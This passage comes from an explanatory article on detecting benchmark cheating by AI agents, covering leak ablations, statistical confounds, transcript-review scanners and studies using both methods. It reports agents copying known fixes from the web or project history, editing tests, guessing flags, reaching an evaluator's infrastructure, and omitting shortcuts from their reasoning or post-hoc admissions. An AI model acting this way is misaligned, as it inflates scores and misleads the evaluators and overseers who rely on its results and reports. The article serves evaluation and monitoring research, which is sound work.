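share of runs that use the leak = share that find it × share of those that then use it

The admin folder is in the agent's workspace, where an agent is likely to notice it, so the Terminal-Bench experiment mainly measures the last term. This setup is a fair model of some real leaks, such as the solution that CAISI found in a configuration file, but a worse model of a fix buried in a project's history or on an obscure website.

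In the text games, the researchers varied how hard the Wordle solution was to get across six levels, from telling the agent where it was to encrypting it among many irrelevant files. Agents used the solution less often as it became harder to get. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when told its location, but never at the other five levels.

Rates for obvious planted files may therefore overstate how often agents would use a well-hidden leak. But agents can also be more likely to use a real leak than a planted file. Reading a project's history is a normal part of programming, so an agent may find a fix there without looking anywhere that seems forbidden, whereas a cautious model could treat a folder labelled as the benchmark's own solutions as a trap.

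These experiments measure how readily agents use a particular shortcut under given instructions, but they can't show how much of an ordinary benchmark score came from the benchmark's own leaks. The standard version of Terminal-Bench has no admin folder, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 34.5% does not mean that a third of its usual passes are suspect. Even a model that opens every planted file could have earned its usual score honestly if the standard environment contained no leaks.

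Evaluators could combine the two approaches by monitoring leaks that already exist. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends placing hidden random values, which an honest agent has no reason to see, in every source that might help an agent cheat. An evaluator could put such a value in the later versions of a project's code and search each run's record for it. This would identify the runs that reached the leak, and it would not make the leak easier to find. The evaluator could then remove the later versions and rerun the agent on the same tasks to see how many of its successes had needed them.

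## What else changes when part of the environment is removed

An ablation should change only one thing, but removing part of an environment usually changes several. If an evaluator closes the network and the score falls, the agent may have lost access to leaked answers. Or it may have lost its package installer, wasted steps on failed connections, or had an unlucky run. Seven confounds of this kind can make a route look more or less important than it was.

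### Honest uses that disappear with the route

Agents in CAISI's evaluations used the internet most often to install software packages. Closing the network prevents cheating, but it also prevents honest uses like this one and reading documentation. An agent that can't install a library may be unable to run the project's code, and may submit an untested repair. If that repair fails, the ablation correctly counts the agent's success with the network open as dependent on the network, but this doesn't show whether the agent used a leak.

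An allow-list reduces this problem by letting the agent connect only to sites the evaluator has named, but it also cuts off legitimate sources that nobody thought to include. A blocklist closes only the named sites, so it leaves open any leak that nobody knew about. CAISI, which now restricts access in its own tests, plans to keep monitoring how agents try to use the internet. If agents keep requesting a documentation site that isn't on the allow-list, part of the fall in their score probably comes from losing a legitimate source, and the evaluator can add the site and run the test again.

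Package sites are risky to include on any allow-list because they also host fixed versions of the software under test, which is how o3 obtained a fix in CAISI's own runs. For coding tasks, it is safer to install the necessary packages beforehand and close the network completely. CAISI accepts that some tests need full network access, either because the task is impossible without it or because full access is the most realistic way to measure the best a model can do. In those tests, an evaluator would have to block individual pages.

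### Copies that survive the removal

Incomplete removal has the opposite effect. If half of the runs that depend on a leak can still reach the answer, the score falls by only about half as much as it should. The evaluator believes the answer is out of reach, unlike in an experiment designed to leave a backup route open.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to close two leaks in SWE-bench Pro by replacing each project's history with a single snapshot and blocking five GitHub addresses. It warns that these measures may be incomplete and that more powerful models may find ways around them. The warning seems justified because other sites also host copies of public code. CAIS also keeps the original history hidden inside the container for the scoring step, so removing the history works only if the agent doesn't find the hidden copy. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026),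 agents later in training found many new ways to regain access to fixes after the developers had removed the obvious route.

Removing tools can also fail to make a task impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed the tools considered critical to each task to test whether agents would recognise that the task had become impossible and stop. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. In the rest, an agent may still have had a way to succeed.

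The best place to look for a surviving copy of the leak is the runs that pass after the removal. Evaluators can also put a random value in the leak, as in the monitoring scheme from the previous section, and search the new runs for it. An agent that produces the value after the removal must still have access to a copy.

### Memory

Changing the environment can't remove what a model learned in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested how much models remember about SWE-bench by withholding the code. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given only a project's name and a bug description, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the official fix.

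| Source of the bugs | Tasks | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| Other tasks in the original SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer bugs from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | below 53% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 76%. Some descriptions, including 27% of those in Verified, reveal the file's path, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded them.

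These results are good evidence that the models know these projects, but weaker evidence that they remember particular fixes. A model that has learned how Django organises its files can often guess where a bug is, and that knowledge would also help with a new Django bug. The comparison with newer bugs from the same projects comes closer to isolating memory of the benchmark, and there the gap is only about 8 to 10 points at either end of the range. Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each passage that the official fix changes. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. This is more direct evidence of recall, although a model could guess a very short passage from the lines before it.

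*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a much larger gap. From the bug description alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file in the official fix for 65% of Verified tasks but only 12% of tasks in BeetleBox, a comparable collection of bugs. However, naming every file is harder when a fix covers several files. The model named at least one correct file for 73% of Verified tasks and 43% of BeetleBox tasks, a much smaller ratio. When the researchers also supplied a list of the project's files, the model found at least one correct file slightly more often on a January 2025 set of newer bugs (87%) than on Verified (84%). Memory probably helps on Verified, but the headline claim that the models were up to six times better there exaggerates the effect.

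Memory doesn't bias the comparison between two environments, because the model remembers the same things in both. But some of the successes that remain after an evaluator closes every leak may be fixes the model remembered, and memory may also be why closing the leaks lowered the success rate so little.

An evaluator can run the model without tools to see what it already knows, and can use tasks newer than its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does both for search agents. Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then had annotators write 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of these correctly. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3%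 on BrowseComp.

The paper describes this as a fall of roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its table of scores, nine models fell by 27 to 36 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 23 and DeepSeek v3.2 by 14. The new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people searching the web solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. But memory may not account for the whole fall, because agents can find copies of BrowseComp online, as the *Glasseek* experiment showed, and few if any copies of the new questions could have existed yet. MiniMax M2.5 also answered far more questions from memory than the other open models, yet its score fell by 32 points, about as much as theirs.

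A model may already know something that helps it answer new questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which also draws on recent facts, reports scores of up to almost 11% without tools, so the no-tool run is worth keeping even when the questions are new. *DeepStress* (2026) recommends a no-tool run for any evaluation of search agents on HotpotQA, an older set of questions. It found that agents answered many of these questions correctly even when every relevant document they retrieved was wrong.

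### Agents that behave differently after the removal

Removing part of the environment can stop an agent from using abilities it still has. In another experiment from *LiveBrowseComp*, agents searched a fixed collection of documents. People had marked the documents that supported each answer, and the researchers deleted those, leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models correctly answered an average of 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. The same models had averaged 26.1% with no search tool.

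The way an evaluator removes the evidence can therefore change the result a lot. MiniMax M2.5 answered 73% of BrowseComp's questions with live web search, 44.5% with no tools and 8% with search but no supporting documents. Search appears to contribute about 29 points when the evaluator turns it off, but 65 when the evaluator deletes the evidence. The experiment with deleted evidence used a fixed collection and a subset of the questions, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

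The researchers argue that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. More than half of the search queries did start from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved. Some agents may also have sensibly declined to give an answer they couldn't support, which the scoring would count as a failure. The misleading documents probably hurt performance too. *DeepStress* found that agents scored almost zero on BrowseComp questions when all the relevant documents were wrong, and concludes that these questions depend on retrieved evidence. But the agents may have known some of the answers and abandoned them.

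Agents can also waste steps on a tool that no longer works. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, when planning one step at a time, often repeated a failed search word for word. It made at least one repeated call on 30–45% of tasks under normal conditions, and on 66.9% of one set of tasks when each search returned only one result. This matters most when steps are limited. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, allows 20 turns per request, so five wasted turns would use up a quarter of them. An agent that runs out of turns this way may have been able to finish the task without the missing tool.

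A missing tool or a blocked path may also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports a search of 1,680 runs for remarks of this kind. The clear cases came mostly from Gemini Pro in runs where the researchers had blocked a path. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) reports almost no such remarks in an experiment where the reliability of different groups of tools changed. One model never mentioned a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and another did so in 37 of 44,240. Suspicion therefore seems to depend a lot on the model and on how artificial the obstacle looks. Both searches may have missed suspicions that the models didn't put into words.

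Evaluators can limit these effects by keeping the tools and their descriptions the same and changing only what the tools return. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), for example, made one decisive record unavailable without altering the task or the tool interface. Evaluators can also compare the number of steps, failed calls and timeouts before and after the removal. If many more runs reach the step limit afterwards, they should raise the limit and repeat the runs.

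### The harness

The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. CAIS checked its setup for SWE-bench Pro by running three OpenAI models in both Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line, and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

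Comparing OpenAI's published scores with CAIS's Terminus-2 scores doesn't isolate the effect of leaks, even though CAIS had tried to close them, because the harnesses also differed. GPT-5.4 mini scored 16.1 points lower in Terminus-2, but the difference between harnesses accounts for 12.4 of those points, leaving 3.7 for leaks, hardware, settings and chance together. For the nano model, the harness accounts for 14.7 of the 15 points. If leaks explained such differences, closing them would have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 56.7% in Terminus-2 and 53.4% in Anthropic's published results.

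A fixed correction for each harness won't solve this, because which of two harnesses does better can depend on the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this in an analysis of 254 public SWE-bench submissions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Different teams built these systems at different times, so the harness may not account for the whole range. Even submissions with the same harness and model differed by a median of 5.4 percentage points, and one combination rose from 198 solved tasks to 314 across three submissions.

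An ablation needs the same harness version, settings and limits in the runs with and without the route. Repeating the ablation in a second harness would show whether the result holds more widely. Scores may differ a lot between the two harnesses, but the result holds if removing the route lowers them by a similar amount in each.

### A web that changes between runs

If an evaluator runs the baseline in March and the ablation in April, the web will have changed in between. New pages may make a question easier, and old ones may disappear. The search tool's provider may also change how it ranks results without telling anyone.

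Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured how much the search tool matters by holding the documents constant. They built the document collection that *LiveBrowseComp* later deleted evidence from. To do this, they gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it search for pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that these pages were enough to answer the question and adding others where necessary. The final benchmark has 830 of the original 1,266 questions and 100,195 documents, including an average of about 76 distracting ones per question.

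With these documents fixed, replacing a classic keyword search engine with a modern one raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4's from 15.5% to 36.1%. A change like this between two runs on the live web could easily hide the effect of a leak or be mistaken for one, since blocking leaks in the *Glasseek* experiment changed overall scores by at most 5.1 points.

A fixed collection lets an evaluator delete one document and keep everything else the same. But Chen and colleagues can't rule out that some useful documents remain unmarked, so deleting all the marked ones may still leave an answer in the collection. The collection also contains only text and may favour pages that o3 finds easily. To study leaks on the live web, an evaluator would have to save the leaking pages along with the others.

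When an agent must use the live web, the evaluator can run each task with and without the route on the same day, choosing at random which comes first. Changes to the web then affect both conditions about equally.

### Chance

To see how much of a loss could be due to chance, suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once with a route open and once with it closed. Sixty tasks go from pass to fail, 20 go from fail to pass, and the other 420 have the same result both times.

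Net loss: (60 − 20) / 500 = 0.08, or 8 points

To see how precise this estimate is, give each task a score of 1 if the agent lost it, −1 if the agent gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these scores is the net loss. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an average, is the square root of their variance divided by the number of tasks:

Standard error: √[((60 + 20) / 500 − 0.08²) / 500] = 0.0175, or about 1.75 points

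A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the loss is probably between 4.6 and 11.4 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing one model in two environments. If the evaluator had only the two scores, say 70% and 62%, and treated them as coming from separate sets of tasks, the difference would have a standard error of about 3 points and an interval from 2 to 14 points. Pairing is more precise because tasks that are easy or hard in both environments don't add noise to the comparison.

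McNemar's test asks whether chance alone could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 420 tasks that didn't change. If closing the route made no difference, each of the other 80 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 occurs about once in 100,000 times. With fewer than about 25 changed tasks, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Liu and colleagues used the exact version on the top 30 entries for SWE-bench Verified, comparing each with the one below it. None of the 29 differences was statistically significant. Neighbouring entries typically differed by one in the total number of tasks solved, but had different results on 61 individual tasks.

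A route can have an effect even when removing it produces no statistically significant change. In the worked example, a true loss of 2 points would usually go undetected. An evaluator who wants to claim that a route hardly matters should report the confidence interval and check that even its upper end is small.

### Repeated runs

One run per condition can detect a loss of 8 points, but many of the effects in earlier sections are smaller. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two harnesses. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses words. Across ten identical runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't make the scores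 more stable.

Small early differences between runs can lead to different results. In one pair of runs on a Django task, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or word fragments). One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes two full runs in each condition, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. By this calculation, one run before a removal and one after can't establish a 2-point effect.

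The best models of late 2026 are stronger than these and may be more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. In *EvoWeb*, the overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three repeated evaluations for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The gaps between tiers of models were 0.05 or more.

Results can also vary within a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Scores varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the spread between the averages. A rare shortcut can therefore determine a ranking based on best attempts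 yet have almost no effect on the average, which is what an ablation usually measures.

Repeating runs reduces the noise within each task but doesn't add independent tasks, so the evaluator should average the attempts for each task and then compare the averages. Jarmak describes an experiment with three repeats of five tasks in which the difference between two configurations was not significant after this averaging. Tasks that share a source may not be independent either. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so a removal that accidentally breaks one project's setup may make all of that project's tasks fail. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such groups, and in one reading test they were three times larger than the ordinary ones.

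### Two control runs

Evaluators can measure some of this variation directly by rerunning the agent with nothing removed. They can also remove something irrelevant, which works like a placebo in a drug trial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the first approach in a different setting, comparing two samples from the same model to check that its method doesn't detect a change when there is none.

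Here is how the two controls might look for the 500 tasks in the worked example. All the figures are invented.

| Second run | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 22 | 20 | 0.4 points |
| Irrelevant website blocked | 35 | 20 | 3.0 points |
| Leaking website blocked | 60 | 20 | 8.0 points |

In the first row, about 20 tasks change in each direction by chance, so many of the 60 tasks lost in the third row would probably have been lost even with the leak in place. The control in the first row is even more important when an evaluator reruns only successes, because chance can then only lower the count. *From Evidence to Action* includes two runs of its unchanged condition, but its confidence intervals don't account for variation between repeated runs. Comparing those two runs would help show how large that variation is.

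Judging by the second row, blocking any website seems to lower the agent's score by about 3 points, perhaps because the agent wastes steps on error messages. The other 5 points or so would then come from losing the leaking site's content. To get a standard error for this figure, the evaluator should compare the second and third conditions directly, task by task. The irrelevant site should produce the same error message as the leaking one, and agents should try to visit it about as often, since blocking a site they never visit wouldn't affect their behaviour.

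A placebo doesn't measure how much the agent relies on honest uses of the site that leaks. If that site is GitHub, blocking an unrelated site leaves GitHub's documentation available, so the remaining 5 points may still include the loss of honest uses like reading it. The evaluator can check this by blocking GitHub on similar tasks whose solutions nobody has published. The agent can't find leaked solutions to those tasks, so any drop in score beyond the placebo's would have to come from losing honest uses of GitHub.

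## Reading the transcripts instead

An ablation can test only the routes that the evaluator already suspects. In transcript review, people or language models read the records of finished runs and classify how the agent reached its result. In one Cybench run that CAISI reviewed, GPT-5 downloaded published walkthroughs, searched them for text in the flag format and submitted the match. The model clearly used the walkthroughs, but the transcript can't show whether it could have solved the challenge without them.

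### CAISI's review system

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that has language models read them first, described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). For each benchmark, CAISI writes a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes a general category for any other cheating. A separate flag marks cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution. The reviewer model receives the rubric, the transcript, the agent's score and the intended solution (the official fix for SWE-bench Verified, or a walkthrough or working exploit for Cybench).

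Three different models review each transcript. For every category that applies, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. In its published figures, CAISI counts a detection when the average confidence is at least 5. One reviewer can't produce a detection alone, because the three scores must total at least 15. This guards against one model's false alarms, but the tool also misses any shortcut that only one model recognises. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

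The reviewers made many mistakes until CAISI gave them more context. Designers of hacking challenges hide flags in many places, and the reviewers often mistook a legitimate discovery for a shortcut. They became much more reliable once they had the walkthroughs. They also struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gives them the score. Rewriting the unclear rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms, presumably because the reviewers had a clearer standard.

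CAISI developed its rubrics by starting with reviewers that flagged too much. An early version might flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Staff read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the rubric, using disagreements between reviewers to find unclear rules. Starting broad makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but probably won't look at a transcript that no reviewer flagged.

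### Rare successes and common attempts

CAISI applied the tool to transcripts it had collected for other purposes, from models released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often cheating produced a successful solution. Hamin and Edelman describe these rates as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | How the agent cheated | Share of transcripts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
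| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 runs), o3 (1 run) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2 runs) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini (5 runs) |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Produced the required effect without the specified flaw | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

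The cheating was more concentrated than the averages show. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, and all five cases in the third row came from o4-mini. That is 1% of its runs, five times the average across the five models. The percentages are also based on all runs, including failures, so cheating accounts for a larger share of the passes.

CAISI analyzed only 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and the cheating was concentrated in a few of them, where several models exploited the same gaps. The 4.8% figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks CAISI included and is a poor guide to how often these models would cheat elsewhere.

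Models tried shortcuts far more often than the shortcuts worked. In CAISI's analysis of flag guessing, all 14 models guessed on at least one Cybench task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. On CVE-Bench, at least seven models edited their own copy of the target's source code, which had no effect on the server they were supposed to attack. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files in at least one run, but the scoring system restores the originals before grading.

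An ablation would not have detected any of these attempts, because removing a route that never leads to a pass leaves the score unchanged. An evaluator who only wants to correct a score can ignore them, but they help predict what an agent will do in an environment with weaker protections. Editing the tests failed on SWE-bench Verified only because the files were restored.

AISI found frequent attempts to cheat in newer models too. In its own capture-the-flag tests, a language model monitored every run and labelled both the whole run and its individual actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so GPT-5.4 may not cheat more often than GPT-5.6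 Sol, at 12.6%. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the way developers train a model has a large influence.

These rates are much higher than those in CAISI's table, mainly because they count attempts. AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model cheated successfully in those results without being caught. That assurance depends on how well the reviewers recognise cheating.

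### How accurate the reviewers are

In 2026, researchers at AISI, CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions published a joint guide to this kind of analysis. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use the word "scanner" for any automated method of detecting a pattern in transcripts. Their seven steps are to:

1. decide what the analysis is for
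2. assemble the transcripts
3. read some of them
4. turn the general question into specific signals
5. build a scanner for those signals
6. check the scanner against correct labels, usually from people
7. use the results

They illustrate the steps with agents that refuse to do Cybench tasks. A keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" missed refusals worded differently. A scanner based on a language model achieved an F1 score of 0.998 at telling refusals from other runs. F1 combines the share of the scanner's flags that are correct with the share of refusals it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The scanner also chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether the scanner used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

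Scanners for cheating are unlikely to do as well. Refusals are relatively easy to classify, and a single researcher labelled the whole validation set. Deciding whether a search was legitimate is harder, and researchers disagree even about whether listing a project's full history counts as cheating. For subjective judgements like this, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters, ideally unaware of what the scanner decided. They also recommend revalidating a scanner whenever the model behind it changes.

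CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs, which would be 30 runs in 10,000. Even a scanner that correctly classified 99% of the cheating runs and 99% of the others would catch nearly all of the 30 but also flag about 100 honest runs, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. People therefore need to check the flags before anyone reports a rate.

Checking the flagged transcripts doesn't reveal cheating the scanner missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the transcripts the scanner did not flag, but when cheating is this rare, a random sample of a few hundred may well contain no cases. They suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and having people label the results.

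*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* is a more relevant test of accuracy. One of its four scanners looked for information an agent could obtain to pass without doing the intended task. The scanners found confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would have struggled to find unaided. They also missed faults, and their accuracy varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model doing the scanning. The human graders could see the scanners' output while labelling the 742 test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

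The same study calculated how many transcripts an evaluator has to review before finding nothing becomes good evidence. If a fraction r of runs contain a violation and a reviewer notices a fraction s of those, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is

(1 − r × s)^n

An evaluator needs about 75 transcripts to rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence if human readers notice 80% of violations, or about 120 if a scanner detects half. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% with that scanner would take about 2,000 transcripts.

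This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to notice any violation. If an agent uses a shortcut that the reviewer doesn't recognise as one, s is zero for that shortcut, and reviewing more transcripts won't help. Reviewers can record unfamiliar shortcuts under CAISI's general category, but they still have to notice them. Giving reviewers the intended solution probably helps, because they can then question any pass that was achieved another way. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading successful runs that were suspiciously short, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

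### Recorded actions and stated reasons

Transcripts contain two kinds of evidence about how an agent succeeded. The harness records the agent's tool calls and their outputs whether or not the agent mentions them. The agent writes the reasoning and the final report, so they are reliable only if the agent is candid.

AISI tested that candour by asking models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was permitted. AISI says some of these answers may be genuine misunderstandings, but they would still mislead an evaluator who relied on them.

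The models' reasoning was not much better. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of its cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have caught at most 13% of the known cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Sol. The real shares could be lower, because the figures cover only cases detected by AISI's monitor, which may be more likely to miss cheating that models don't mention.

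Training can also make a model less candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

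Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that shortcuts rose by 26%, as those features did. The totals would then be roughly as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A reviewer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%, but the actual number of shortcuts had risen by about a quarter. When Google hid the reasoning from the training process in a comparable run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to mention shortcuts less often.

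Google could still find the unmentioned shortcuts because they left traces in the solutions. Likewise, if an agent downloads a walkthrough, the tool call remains in the transcript even if the agent never mentions it. Evaluators can search for some actions without judging the agent's motives. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, has a judge that checks agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and marks any runs containing them for review. *Transect* (2026), a tool for navigating long transcripts, has some scanners that extract recorded events and others that use a language model to classify behaviour. Every entry links back to the original transcript so that people can check it.

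Recorded actions still need interpretation. CAISI found runs in which Opus 4 had looked at later changes to the project it was repairing, but none in which it had viewed the official fix for its task. In one of these runs, Opus 4 found a change to the tests for the bug. A scanner that flagged all access to later versions would have flagged these runs along with those in which o3 copied a fix.

Some routes leave little or no record. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need a tool call, and may not mention that it remembers. If an agent writes a program that reads many files, the harness may record only the program and what it prints. The monitor on a planted file avoids this problem, but only for that file. Agents can also act outside the environment. When AISI accidentally made one of its tasks impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an external service to try to reach AISI's evaluation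 infrastructure, and set off a security alert. A transcript would normally include the agent's instructions to such a service, but not everything that happened there.

### Finding routes nobody suspected

Transcript review can find leaks that an evaluator would not have thought to remove. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which collected 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, used a review tool called Docent to find a data leak in an agent built for τ-bench, a test of customer-service work. The fault was in the agent's own design, so removing only suspicious websites and files from the environment would have left it in place.

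Terminal-Bench has had similar problems with agents that outside companies submit to its public ranking. ForgeCode's agent begins by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it copied the task's solution from the internet into that file. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests into the environment during setup, which the company called an accident. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions in the program for its agent, OB-1. Closing the network would have stopped ForgeCode's agent from fetching solutions, but it would not have removed the tests Pilot uploaded or the solutions stored in OB-1. Transcript review could also miss OB-1's solutions if the program passed them to the model without recording where they came from.

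Reviewing transcripts also lets evaluators label each run and correct scores case by case, which is usually impossible with an ablation's average. Terminal-Bench changed the affected ForgeCode runs to zero and kept the rest. A zero penalises the agent for using a leak, whether or not it needed the leak to succeed. Cursor and Anthropic have also used reviewers to label individual results.

Old transcripts remain useful when someone discovers a new leak. After users found that agents could read later versions of the code in SWE-bench, they checked the published transcripts to see which submissions had done so. An ablation would have required running every agent again, which is expensive and may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn the model. Partly for this reason, CAISI encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, or at least those for a representative subset of tasks.

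CAISI suggests that evaluators find the affected runs afterwards and discard them by hand when cheating is rare. When it is common, they can add a language model to the scoring system to automatically fail any run that breaks the rules. Automatic penalties would be a bad choice at the rates CAISI found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, because a model that wrongly flagged 1% of honest passes would probably remove more honest passes than dishonest ones.

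Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run and has an AI judge review each one. Reviewing only passing runs is enough to protect the ranking, although it misses failed attempts to cheat. Submitters can challenge the judge's decisions, and Terminal-Bench plans to publish the judge so that they can check their own runs first. This makes the process fairer and exposes the judge's errors. But a developer could also use the published judge to adjust an agent until the judge stops flagging it, and Google's training run suggests that an agent under that kind of pressure may learn to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

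## Studies that used both methods on the same benchmark

Transcript review counts the successes in which an agent used a leak, and an ablation measures how many successes the agent loses when the leak is removed. The few evaluators who have published both figures for the same benchmark found that agents used leaks in far more successes than they needed them for.

### Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro

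Cursor, which sells a coding agent, published such a comparison in 2026 and included its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain describes an AI agent that audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. The auditor saw the problem description and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs.

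Hiding the result prevented the auditor from treating a pass as evidence of copying. Unlike CAISI, Cursor only needed to know whether the agent had retrieved the fix, and could match the labels with the scores afterwards.

In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. One agent found an online copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the official fix, and another obtained hidden tests and wrote the error message those tests checked for into its code.

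Sometimes the environment prompted the search. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual came from a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine, but it was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then reran both benchmarks in a stricter harness. It replaced each project's history with a single snapshot and blocked network access except to approved sites that host software packages. The table shows the results at the highest effort setting Cursor reports for each model.

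| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
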